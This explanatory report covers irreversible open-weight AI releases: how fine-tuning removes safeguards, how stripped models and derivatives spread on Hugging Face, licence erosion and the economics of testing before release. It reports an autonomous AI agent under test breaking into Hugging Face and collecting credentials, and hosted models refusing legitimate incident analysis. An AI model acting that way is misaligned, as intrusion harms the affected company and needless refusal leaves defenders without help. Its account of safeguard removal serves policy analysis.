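# Evidence required before releasing AI models whose effects cannot be recalled

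## What does it mean for an AI model's effects to persist?

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is a computer program that learns from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote out. Companies that build these models usually either keep them on their own servers and let people use them over the internet, or publish them as files that anyone can download. Nobody can recall a published model, even if it turns out to be dangerous, so researchers and governments have begun to ask what a developer should show before publishing one, and who should judge whether it is enough. Most of these models are general-purpose, meaning that they can do many kinds of task, most of which the developer never specified.

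### Weights, fine-tuning and safeguards

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts them repeatedly until the outputs fit the examples, so the weights hold what the model has learned, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) explain in *Beyond the Binary*. Whoever has the file of weights has, for most purposes, the model. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Copying the file is cheap because it takes only a download, although running the largest models requires powerful hardware.

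Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on additional data. A hospital might fine-tune a model on medical notes, or a law firm on contracts. Fine-tuning takes far less data and computing power than the original training. The same method that makes a model better at drafting contracts can also make it stop refusing dangerous requests.

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. Developers build some safeguards into the weights by training the model to decline certain requests. They place others around the model, such as a filter that screens what users type, or staff who look for abusive accounts. Someone who runs the weights on their own computer can leave out the surrounding safeguards. The built-in ones take some work to remove, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes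 that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo them in any model, so a defence can at best make removing them laborious. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, warns that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can also weaken safeguards unintentionally.

A hosted model is one that users reach only through its developer's servers, using a chat application or an API (application programming interface), which lets other software send it requests. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Some arrangements fall in between, such as when developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model without giving them the weights. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), a release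 becomes irreversible once the weights are downloadable. "Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source", since most developers who publish weights keep back the training data and code, so outsiders can alter the model but not rebuild it from scratch.

### What a developer can still do after release

OpenAI has released both hosted and open-weight models. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then a hosted model in its ChatGPT service. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. In August of that year it published gpt-oss-120b with open weights. Casper and colleagues, who compare the two cases, report that the open model is downloaded more than three million times a month. If that model had shown the same faults, OpenAI could have published a better version and asked people to switch, but it could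 not have withdrawn the copies they had already downloaded.

| Action | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | The developer can check who its customers are and watch requests for signs of misuse. | The developer cannot see private use. It can study public traces, such as modified versions on hosting sites. |
| Patch | One fix reaches every user. | The developer can publish a corrected version, but users may keep the old one. |
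| Restrict | The developer can filter requests, close accounts or limit access to chosen groups. | Licence terms can forbid some uses, but the developer has little means of enforcing them. |
| Withdraw | The developer can switch the model off for everyone. | The developer and hosting sites can delete the download pages. Existing copies still work. |

On licences, Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Meta's open-weight models served Chinese military purposes, which Meta's terms explicitly prohibited.

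On 12 June 2026 the US government put export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the newest hosted models from the company Anthropic. The controls barred foreign nationals from using them. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports the government's stated fear that hostile actors could get round the models' safeguards. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic suspended both models for everybody because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The government first let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies return to Mythos, and Anthropic restored access to both models on 1 July. If Anthropic had published the weights, it could not have suspended the models for everybody, because people could have kept running their own copies.

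Hosting gives this control only while the weights stay secure. A thief who copies them can use them as if they had been openly released. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025, but they doubt that AI data centres could withstand the best-resourced attackers.

### Copies, derivatives, outputs and dependence

People who speak of a model's lasting effects may mean any of four things, and withdrawal does something different to each.

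**Copies of the weights.** Withdrawing a hosted model ends access to it, because the developer and its contractors hold the only copies of the weights. Deleting an open-weight model's download page hinders casual users, but a determined user can find a copy that somebody stored or posted elsewhere. The site Pirate Face (*Turn AI into torrents that live forever*) offers models from Hugging Face, the main repository for open models, as files that many users' computers store and share with one another. Its operators say they want models to survive removal by any single host.

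**Derivatives.** A derivative is a model that someone makes by modifying a released one, for example through further training, merging or compression. Derivatives of an open-weight model still work after the original is withdrawn, because they don't depend on it. Tse and colleagues describe how one professional team can strip a model's safeguards and post the result, which ordinary users without that skill then download and run. Taking derivatives down one at a time has achieved little so far. In October 2026 Hugging Face removed a version of the open-weight model GLM-5.3 that its maker had advertised for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that thousands of models with stripped safeguards stayed up, including some from the same maker.

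Hosted models can have derivatives too. A version that a customer fine-tuned on the developer's servers disappears when the developer closes the service. Distillation is harder to reverse. It trains a "student" model to imitate a stronger one, which requires only the stronger model's outputs. If someone trains a student before the developer withdraws the hosted model, the student remains, and it can retain some of the hosted model's abilities.

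**Outputs with lasting consequences.** Most model outputs no longer matter a week later, but some have lasting effects. A faked video keeps circulating, and a published method of attacking a software flaw keeps working until the software's maker fixes the flaw and users install the fix. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Withdrawing a hosted model stops it from producing more harmful outputs but doesn't remove the existing ones. Withdrawing an open-weight model may not even stop new ones. Dealing with existing outputs is mostly up to others, such as the software's maker, the platform that carries the video, or the police.

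Withdrawing a model can itself harm users who depend on it. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default in August 2025 and scheduled the end of API access to GPT-4o for February 2026. Many users had treated the older model as a companion or a substitute for a therapist, and *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) describes a backlash so strong that OpenAI temporarily restored it for paying customers. Users whose posts appear in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) mourned it as they would a person; one missed a character called Rui, who the user believed existed only in GPT-4o. *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025), an analysis of users' reactions in Japanese and other languages, argues that such attachment makes models harder to retire, and that companies may therefore keep older ones in service despite known safety weaknesses. This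 argument is based more on research into consumer brands than on an observed pattern, though OpenAI's temporary restoration of GPT-4o is consistent with it.

After the June suspension, the law firm Steptoe advised against relying on a single tool or model for anything critical, in *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order*. Open weights reduce the risk of losing access, because a business that has built its product on a downloaded model can keep running it even if the developer or a government removes the download page.

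### Irreversible release and irreversible harm

A release is irreversible if the developer cannot withdraw the model from those who have it. An irreversible harm is one that nobody can repair, such as a death or the exposure of a secret. Discussions of open weights often treat the two as the same, but either can occur without the other.

In July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, reached some internal datasets and collected several credentials. The agent was a model that OpenAI was still testing, as CBS News reported in *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI had not released the model to the public in any form. Hugging Face could replace the credentials and rebuild the affected machines, but leaked data cannot be made private again. A model can therefore cause permanent harm even if its developer keeps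 it on its own servers.

Persistence without harm is common but gets less attention. A small open-weight model that transcribes speech will stay in circulation indefinitely and may never hurt anyone. Tse and colleagues would allow full open release where the risk stays broadly acceptable even after someone maliciously modifies the model. As of July 2025, Özcan and colleagues had seen no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models. They were right not to take this as proof of safety, because the record comes from weaker models than those developers now publish.

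An irreversible release removes the developer's means of stopping ongoing harm. Scammers can use a hosted model only until the developer notices and blocks them, but they can keep using an open-weight model for as long as it is useful to them. Releasing the weights does not necessarily make a model dangerous, but it makes any harm much harder to stop. Before publishing the weights, a developer therefore needs to know how much harm people could do with them, including after modifying them.

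Timing also matters because, as Tse and colleagues note, a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. Waiting preserves both options, which is an argument for caution when there is little evidence (the section on irreversible choices discusses how strong an argument). However, people go without the benefits in the meantime.

### The benefits of open weights

The Hugging Face intrusion also illustrates those benefits well. The company's staff had a log of more than 17,000 events to analyse and turned first to leading hosted models. These blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines. They finished in hours what would usually take days, and the attacker's data and the credentials in it stayed on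 the company's systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) may favour open models, since hosting them is the company's business. Still, the obstacle was practical and would have stopped a hospital or a bank in the same position. A more everyday benefit is privacy, because an organisation can use an open-weight model on sensitive records without sending them to anyone.

Open weights also allow outside scrutiny. Researchers who hold the weights can check a developer's claims without the developer's permission, and some work on how models function internally is impossible through an API. Casper and colleagues, whose paper is mostly about risks, credit the open release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model near the frontier. Outsiders may find a flaw sooner, but with open weights the developer cannot make users install the fix.

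Open weights also let people adapt a model to needs that a large company might never serve. Bengio and colleagues mention minority languages, and stress that communities in poorer regions could otherwise be shut out. The political argument is that if anyone can run and modify a capable model, a few firms and countries have less power to decide what AI does and for whom. The monetary value of these benefits is unclear. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of open-weight models themselves and had to reason from the value of open-source software and open science.

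### Registration, approval and monitoring

Governments already regulate other products that are hard to recall once in use, such as chemicals and medicines. Three of the regulatory tools they use recur in proposals for AI.

Registration requires a company to file specified information about a product before marketing it. The company does not necessarily have to wait for a favourable decision.

Under pre-market approval, a company may not release a product until a regulator has reviewed the required tests and consented, even if the company believes its own tests are good enough.

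Post-market monitoring means collecting evidence about a product in use and having the power to correct or withdraw it. With an open-weight model, the evidence is hard to collect, and no regulator can recall the copies people have.

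## How do released models and their effects spread?

Most of what researchers know about the spread of open-weight models comes from Hugging Face. People who post a modified model there (a "child") can name the model they started from (its "parent"), and researchers use this information to build family trees. The trees leave out models that people modify in private or post without naming a parent, so the true number of modified models is higher.

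### Family trees and downloads

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped the family trees among the 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face. One of their smaller examples, IBM's Granite 3.1, had 146 derivatives over five generations. Eighteen came directly from IBM's model. Most of these were quantizations, compressed versions that store each weight less precisely so that the model fits on cheaper hardware, and only two had derivatives of their own. Many larger families are also broad and shallow, but some chains run to nearly 40 generations.

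*Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) found that 52 of 4,121 base models were the source of 80% of all fine-tuned versions. Reviewing those 52 before release would have covered the starting point of most fine-tuning on Hugging Face, though nobody could have known in advance which 52 to pick.

The most popular model family changes over time. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 prominent language models from November 2023 to March 2026, using Hugging Face's download records and, later, daily snapshots. By the end of that period, Alibaba's Qwen models had 942 million downloads and Meta's Llama models had 476 million. Qwen's share of new derivative models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026.

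These figures count downloads rather than people. Lambert and Brand include every request for a model's files, even from automated software tests, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million customers adds only one. For *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), Longpre, Akiki and colleagues had better data: Hugging Face's full download history from June 2020 to August 2025. They could count each user at most once a day per model, which left 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models. Models from before 2023 still had a suspiciously large share, because outdated software keeps downloading them without really using them. Downloads are therefore better for comparing recent models with each other than for estimating how many people a model reaches.

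### Versions without safeguards

Three studies have counted the models on Hugging Face whose makers deliberately removed the safeguards: *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), *Uncensored AI in the Wild* by Sokhansanj (2025) and *Uncensored Open-weight Models* by the firm 10a Labs (2026).

| Study | Period | How the researchers identified the models | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | To March 2025 | Machine learning from a small set of known examples, applied to more than 700,000 language models | 11,598 models |
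| Sokhansanj | To 9 September 2025 | Keywords in names, tags and descriptions | 8,608 model pages |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to early March 2026 | Keywords and the pages of prolific makers, which a language model then sorted | 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies |

None of these counts is exact. 10a Labs did not have people check the language model's sorting. Sokhansanj's keywords include "roleplay", so his count may include models that nobody meant to make dangerous. He gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 of the models, and they complied with 80% on average, compared with 19% for unmodified models. This confirms that removing safeguards works in typical cases, but not that all 8,608 models belong in the count.

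Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads for the whole group, only slightly more than the 38.4 million for a single ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* reports an average of 15,461 downloads per model, which implies a total near 180 million. A few very popular models probably explain much of the difference, since even the tenth model on that study's list had 2.6 million downloads. Models without safeguards are a small part of what people download from the site, but they have been downloaded at least tens of millions of times.

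There is little evidence on how soon such versions appear. Sokhansanj saw their number jump after major base models came out. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) puts the delay for some large models at days, without giving measurements. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, an opinion piece by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, mentions hundreds of versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss since its release, but not when the first one appeared. Someone could measure the delay fairly easily, because Hugging Face records when each model is uploaded. The delay matters most to defenders, who might use it to prepare.

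### What happens to licence terms

Some developers forbid harmful uses in the licence and expect people who modify the model to pass the terms on. Many popular models never had such terms. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that 61.4% of the top 500 models it covers carry standard permissive licences, which place no limits on use, and 17.8% carry custom licences with rules on use.

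Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, studied what happens to restrictions where they do exist. They collected public information on 2,142,823 models in October 2025 and found about a million parent-child links. They identified 1,916 original models whose licences restricted use on ethical grounds, such as a ban on surveillance, and followed 133,812 descendants for up to ten generations. They used a program to check each licence for signs of a restriction, and it was right on 95% of a test set of 200 licences that a person had also labelled.

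The share of descendants that still showed a restriction halved about every 1.31 generations. At that rate, only about a fifth would show one after three generations.

Xu and colleagues also asked whether an outsider could tell from public pages which terms applied to a model. This was possible for 38% of models after one generation. The share rose above half at some points over the next three generations, then fell to 26% at the sixth and 9% at the seventh. They call the seventh generation the "governance horizon" because fewer than a fifth of its models have enough public evidence to judge. The one-fifth threshold is arbitrary, but a 10% threshold would give the same generation and a 30% threshold would give the sixth.

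The restrictions disappear from view because someone has to restate them each time a model is fine-tuned. The model's abilities come with the weights, but the licence notice is passed on only if the person fine-tuning the model copies it. For comparison, Xu and colleagues looked at Python software packages, which list by name the other packages they rely on. Licence terms also weakened over the first steps there, but then levelled off.

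Xu and colleagues stress that a missing notice does not cancel a legal duty. Their result concerns what people can find out, and it comes from one site at one time, but it agrees with other evidence. Laufer and colleagues found that the licence changed in about 15% of 320,065 parent-child pairs, mostly towards fewer restrictions. Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who passes the model on to include the terms, yet some derivatives carry the MIT licence, which has no limits on use. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) reports that use-restricting licences carry over in only 4.2% of cases when people build applications from models. A developer that cites its licence as protection against misuse is therefore relying on terms that many later users will never see.

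### Why flaws spread more easily than corrections

A fine-tuned model inherits any flaw in its base model that fine-tuning does not affect, such as a bias or a weakness to certain malicious inputs. Tse and colleagues warn that when many applications are built on a few base models, one flaw can make those applications fail together.

When the developer corrects the flaw, it publishes new weights. This doesn't change the derivatives, because their makers started from the old weights. Each maker has to learn of the correction and repeat the fine-tuning on the new weights. Others then have to compress the result again, and users have to download it. If anyone along the way has lost interest, the people after them keep the flaw. They may not know about it, because documentation gets shorter with each round of derivatives. Laufer and colleagues found that a derivative's description is on average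 about half as long as that of the model it was made from, and that about 30% of derivatives have automatically generated descriptions.

No one seems to have measured how widely corrected weights spread. The closest evidence concerns the ordinary software that language-model projects use. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) covers 100 updates that dealt with security flaws in such software. The median update came 11 days after a safe version was available, and the slowest took 502 days. The median excludes projects that never updated. Projects probably adopt corrected weights more slowly, because redoing a fine-tune is much harder than replacing a software package.

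A derivative may keep its parent's flaws, but it does not necessarily keep the good behaviour that the parent showed in safety tests. The developer tests one set of weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that a model that passed can have derivatives that would have failed, and that nothing ensures anyone tests them before use. The original's test results reveal less about a derivative the further it is from the original.

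### What limits the spread

The first limit is hardware. About three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (another word for weights), many of which run on a good personal computer. The largest open-weight models are more than a hundred times that size. In January 2026 the programmer Simon Willison expected that Kimi K2.5, a very large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could run on two computers costing $10,000 each. Moonshot released Kimi K3 with open weights in July. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and the Combating Terrorism Center judges it too large for home hardware.

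A hardware cost of twenty thousand dollars will deter a curious teenager but not a criminal group. It also only stops people from running the model themselves. Anyone who can afford the hardware can remove the safeguards and sell access over the internet to customers who need only an account. Tse and colleagues are probably right that for the largest models the risk of misuse lies mainly with well-resourced actors, but only until one of those actors offers the model to others.

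Skill is a weaker limit, because only one person needs it. 10a Labs found that a single account had posted 192 models without safeguards, and that other people had turned these into about 1,800 compressed copies for ordinary computers. At least 1,055 accounts removed safeguards, and only 24% of them also repackaged models. Three accounts made 52% of all compressed copies, sometimes because users asked for a particular model. Running a compressed model takes hardly any skill, since popular programs can download and start one with a single command. 10a Labs also found 1,643 public software projects that use or recommend models without safeguards, and classed a quarter of them as malicious by design.

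Even the first step now takes less skill, because a tool that automates it came into use in November 2025. People posted about 89 new originals a month before then and about 338 a month afterwards. Deleting an account does not remove the copies others have made. One of the three big repackaging accounts, with 936 compressed models, has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs reports that copies of its files are still circulating.

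People also move on to newer models. Llama was the base for 44% of new derivatives in August 2024 and 11% in February 2026. Llama's share of open-model use on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, fell from 37% in January 2025 to zero a year later, according to Lambert and Brand. The data cover only the ten most used open models each month, so zero means that no Llama model was among them.

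As users switch from an old model to newer ones, the old model's flaws matter less because fewer people are exposed to them. Switching does less to reduce misuse, because someone who moves to a newer open-weight model usually gets a more capable one, and someone whose scam already works with the old model can keep using that model.

### How hosted models persist

A hosted model can outlast its withdrawal if someone steals the weights or uses its outputs to train another model. Users' attachment to a model can also delay its withdrawal. The Hugging Face studies show little about this. Xu and colleagues, for instance, excluded every declared parent model that was not on the site, so a model trained on a hosted model's outputs would not appear as its descendant.

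If a thief posts stolen weights online, they can spread in all the ways described above. If the thief keeps them private, only those with the hardware to run a leading model can use them, but a government would have that hardware. The lack of publicly confirmed cases as of December 2025 is weak reassurance, since thieves have good reason to keep quiet and a developer may not notice the copying.

Anyone with an account can distill a model by saving many of its answers and training a student model on them, without breaking into the developer's systems. The developer can close the account if it notices, but it cannot take back the answers. The student is an imperfect copy because it learns best what those answers cover. It learns to refuse dangerous requests only if its training includes such refusals.

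A student model can spread more easily than a stolen original because it can run on less powerful hardware. The Combating Terrorism Center describes distillation as a way to keep much of a large model's performance in a smaller model that runs on modest hardware. If the student's maker publishes its weights, it may therefore run on computers too small to hold the hosted model. It is hard to establish how often this happens, because the maker has little reason to admit where the training data came from, particularly if the hosted model's terms forbid distillation.

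Users who are attached to a hosted model cannot run it themselves after the company retires it. They can only persuade the company to keep it, as GPT-4o's users did for a time. Much of the evidence about these users comes from public posts, and the people who write them are likely to be more attached than the average user, so these posts don't show how common dependence is.

Software can also depend on old models. Longpre and colleagues mention vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. Its automated tests keep downloading OPT-125M, a small model that hardly anyone uses for anything else. If OPT-125M had been a hosted model, withdrawing it would have broken those tests and forced vLLM's developers to choose a replacement. Because the weights are open, the developers can keep using it indefinitely.

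## When does irreversibility justify demanding evidence first?

Waiting before an irreversible release keeps both options open but delays its benefits. Economists have studied this kind of choice since the 1970s, starting with decisions about land.

### The value of keeping an option open

Someone who builds on a wild valley this year and regrets it cannot restore the valley. An owner who waits can still build next year, and by then may know more about what the wild valley is worth. Only an owner who waited can act on that information, so waiting has an extra value that a simple comparison of average costs and benefits misses. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that an owner who accounts for this value will be slower to build than one who ignores it. The economist Claude Henry published a similar result that year and called it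 the "irreversibility effect".

The extra value is usually called option value. It exists even for an owner who cares only about the average outcome and not about risk. But it exists only if the owner learns something by waiting, so irreversibility alone is not a reason to wait. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, argues that a business should commit to an irreversible project only when delay would cost more than the information gained by waiting is worth.

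The result holds most reliably for all-or-nothing choices. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* shows that it can fail when people choose how much to invest rather than whether to invest, for example if they are very unwilling to trade consumption now for consumption later. Publishing a model's weights is close to an all-or-nothing choice, so the simple version of the argument fits it fairly well.

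### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer has finished a model and is deciding whether to publish the weights. If the model is benign, the release is worth 100. There is a 10% chance that the model is harmful, in which case releasing it would cause a loss of 600. Testing the model first would delay the release, causing a loss of 5.

| Choice | Calculation | Average value |
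|---|---|---|
| Release now, no recall possible | 90 − 60 | 30 |
| Wait for a perfect test | 90 − 5 | 85 |
| Release now, recall limits the loss to 20 | 90 − 2 | 88 |
| Wait for a test that catches half of harmful models and passes all benign ones | 90 − 30 − 5 | 55 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then release | 90 − 60 − 5 | 25 |

The irreversible release is worth 30 on average, so a developer who considered only that would go ahead. Waiting for the perfect test is worth 55 more. If the model can be recalled, though, the developer does better to release it now and withdraw it if it proves harmful.

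Even a poor test can be worth waiting for. Let *p* be the chance of harm, *L* the loss from that harm, *c* the share of harmful models that the test catches and *d* the loss from delay. For a release that would otherwise go ahead, testing is worthwhile if *c* × *p* × *L* is greater than *d*. Here *p* × *L* is 60 and *d* is 5, so the test has to catch only about 8% of harmful models to justify the delay. But if the test that catches half of harmful models also permanently blocked more than about 28% of benign ones through false alarms, the developer would do better without it.

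The value of recall depends on how much of the loss it prevents. If recall could only limit the loss to 50, releasing now and waiting for the perfect test would be equally good, and if the remaining loss were above 50, waiting would be better. Some harms, such as a single successful attack on a power grid, happen too fast for recall to help. A developer therefore has reason to test even a hosted model for those harms before giving anyone access.

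The answer also depends heavily on the chance of harm. Below about 0.8%, even the perfect test isn't worth a delay that loses 5. A small model that transcribes speech is probably well below that. If the loss from harm were 60,000 instead of 600, a chance of one in 12,000 would be enough to justify testing. People who disagree about whether to demand evidence often disagree mainly about the chance of harm and the size of the loss.

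### When only use reveals the harm

David Collingridge, who studied how societies control technology, doubted that people would learn about a technology's harms in time to control it. In his 1980 account, which Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, people can still control a technology while it is new but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Once they know, "control has become costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that by then some groups have an interest in the technology and resist change, much as GPT-4o's users did when OpenAI replaced it. Control over a hosted model usually weakens gradually in this way, but a developer that publishes weights loses most of its control on the first day.

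If harms become visible only through use, waiting is hard to justify. The developer in the example would lose 5 by delaying, learn nothing and then face the same choice as before.

*Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2023) presents a mathematical model of this situation. In the model, a regulator can block or allow an activity. If the regulator allows it, everyone learns its true effect after one period, and the regulator can then order the firm to undo it at some cost. The regulator should block the activity beforehand only if it is harmful on average and undoing it costs more than a certain threshold. If undoing it costs less than that, the regulator should allow even an activity that looks harmful on average, because it can stop the bad cases and keep the good ones. Greater uncertainty raises the threshold, so it favours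 going ahead and learning, provided that reversal is possible.

The same pattern holds in the example if the chance of harm rises to 20% and no test exists. An irreversible release is then worth −40, so the regulator should block it. If recall would limit the loss to 20, the release is worth 76, so the regulator should allow it.

At a 10% chance of harm, the irreversible release is still worth 30. If no test could reveal anything, the regulator should allow it, because asking for evidence would only waste time. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. They generally recommend trying a risky AI system on a limited number of users before approving or withdrawing it, and they see Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 as an example. For an irreversible release, their recommendation reduces to allowing it if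 the expected benefits exceed the expected harms and forbidding it otherwise.

That conclusion is too pessimistic about open-weight models, because a developer can run a reversible trial before the irreversible release. It can host the model for some months and then publish the weights. Hosting will not show what people do once they have removed the safeguards, but the developer can remove them from its own copy and test it. The case for demanding evidence therefore depends on how much such tests can reveal.

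Ottaviani and Wickelgren also warn that firms can deliberately make reversal more expensive. They suggest Facebook did this to a possible later break-up when it began integrating its platform with WhatsApp. A developer that publishes a model's weights also chooses to make reversal impossible, usually for better reasons. Either way, the regulator can no longer correct a mistake, which strengthens the case for reviewing the decision beforehand.

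Collingridge advised keeping several technical options available and preferring technologies that people can correct. This advice supports both sides of the argument about open weights, because they give society more suppliers to choose from but are very hard to correct.

### Liability as an alternative

A government could make developers pay for the harm they cause and let them decide how much testing to do, instead of demanding evidence in advance. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) identifies four factors that determine which approach is better: whether firms or the regulator know more about the risk, whether firms could pay for all the harm, whether they might escape being sued, and what each approach costs to administer.

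The second and third matter most for open-weight models. In the example, a developer that could pay 600 and was certain to be sued would expect to pay 60 on average, so it would spend 5 on a perfect test. If it had assets of only 80 and an even chance of escaping a lawsuit, it would expect to pay 4 and skip the test. A real developer might well escape a lawsuit, because the model that did the harm may be a derivative several generations removed from the one it released, with no public record of where it came from.

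Optimism has the same effect. If the developer believes the chance of harm is 0.5%, it expects to pay only 3, even if it is rich and sure to be sued. Guerreiro and colleagues show that this is a general problem when developers are more optimistic than the rest of society. A tax based on expected harm could in principle correct for it, but the government would have to know what each developer really believes. Developers would pretend to be more worried than they are to pay less. Limits on what the government tests or approves don't require that knowledge.

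Liability has an advantage over regulation when firms know more about their own risks than the regulator does. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), the regulator cannot tell how risky each firm is, so it sets one standard for all. Safer firms then take more care than they need to, and more dangerous ones take too little. An AI developer probably knows more than a regulator about how it trained its model, but a government may know more about who would misuse it.

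Shavell finds that combining regulation with liability is often best. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it would need under regulation alone, because the threat of lawsuits pushes the riskier firms to do more than the minimum. If liability is very weak, it adds nothing, and the regulator has to rely on the standard alone. That case seems more realistic for a small developer whose model could cause very large losses.

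*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2022) combines liability with approval before release and withdrawal afterwards. It starts with a probability that a product is good and updates it as evidence comes in. The best policy sets three thresholds for this probability. The firm tests the product while the probability is between the lowest and highest thresholds, abandons it at the lowest, and releases it at the highest. Evidence continues to come in while the product is in use, and the product comes off the market if the probability later drops to the middle threshold.

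Their model extends a 1945 theory by the statistician Abraham Wald, in which adoption is final and there is no third level. Publishing weights is closer to Wald's case. Because nobody can withdraw published weights, a mistaken release does more harm, and the upper level should be higher. Medicines are different. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) point out in *An FDA for AI?* that the regulator can remove an approved drug from the market, which makes approval reversible in practice.

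Henry and colleagues also give an argument for leniency that defenders of open weights could use. When a good product benefits the public far more than its maker, the maker has too little reason to pay for tests and may give up on the product too early. They conclude that the regulator should then ask for less evidence and drop liability, as some governments did for makers of COVID-19 vaccines. This argument could apply to a developer that gives its model away, because the developer captures only a small part of the benefit. But Henry and colleagues assume that the lenient regulator can still withdraw the product later. If developers won't pay for enough testing, having a public body pay for it would be safer than accepting less evidence.

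### Lost benefits and rival releases

Waiting can also do irreversible damage. A patient who dies during the delay cannot benefit from the model afterwards. When Hugging Face's staff needed an open-weight model to investigate the intrusion into their systems, a model released a month later would not have helped. In the example, the loss from delay includes all such harms. If that loss rose above 60, even a perfect test would not be worth waiting for. For the test that catches half of harmful models, the limit is 30.

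A developer that wrongly withholds a benign model can still release it later, so caution loses less than it first appears to, but only if someone reviews the decision. Without that review, a temporary hold loses as much as a ban.

Rivals are a harder problem because one may publish a model that does the same damage. If that is certain, the 600 is lost whatever the developer does, and testing only adds 5 to the loss. If it is only possible, the value of testing falls in proportion to its probability. The perfect test in the example remains worthwhile unless that probability is above about 92%, and the test that catches half remains worthwhile up to about 83%. Because these thresholds are high, a developer would need good evidence that a particular rival was about to release something as dangerous, not just that competitors exist, to justify skipping the test.

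Developers also have an incentive to exaggerate this probability, and if two cite each other, both can skip the test. A rule that binds both would solve this within one country, though whether a government should have the power to enforce it is a separate question. The rule would not bind a developer abroad. Guerreiro and colleagues model only one developer in one country, and they consider international cooperation essential where harms cross borders.

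### The precautionary principle

The example assumes that the developer knows the chance of harm. With a new kind of model, the developer may not know whether the chance is 0.1% or 10%. The precautionary principle is meant for such cases. Under the moderate version that governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Stronger versions require whoever proposes an activity to show that it is safe.

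The legal scholar Cass Sunstein's main objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle, in *Laws of Fear* (2005), is that they forbid every course of action, because precautions carry risks too. Keeping a drug off the market may protect some patients from side effects but leave others to die untreated. Sunstein argues that the principle seems to give clear advice only because people notice some of the risks and overlook the rest. An open-weight model raises the same difficulty, because publishing it may help attackers and withholding it may leave defenders without a tool they need. Still, in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein used the idea of option value to argue that avoiding irreversible harm is worth some sacrifice, though not an unlimited one.

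Some philosophers replied by narrowing the principle. Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), would apply it only where people lack reliable probabilities, the worst outcomes are unacceptable, and they care relatively little about the gains they would give up. This avoids the paralysis, since few choices meet all three conditions. Open release often fails the last condition because the gains matter a great deal to the people who would receive them. Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), adds a consistency test, under which a version of the principle cannot justify a measure that it would also rule out.

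Noah Sachs's *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (2011) defends the strong version as a rule about who has to supply the evidence. The maker must show that the risk is acceptable, not that there is none. Governments already require this of the makers of medicines and pesticides without bringing those industries to a halt. This is a good answer to the charge of paralysis, but it leaves open how much evidence is enough, which depends partly on the cost of delay. At a delay cost of 5, someone who puts the chance of harm at 0.1% would skip the perfect test, while someone who puts it at 10% would insist on it. At a delay cost of 0.5, both would run the test.

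## What must be shown before chemicals, engineered organisms and medicines are released?

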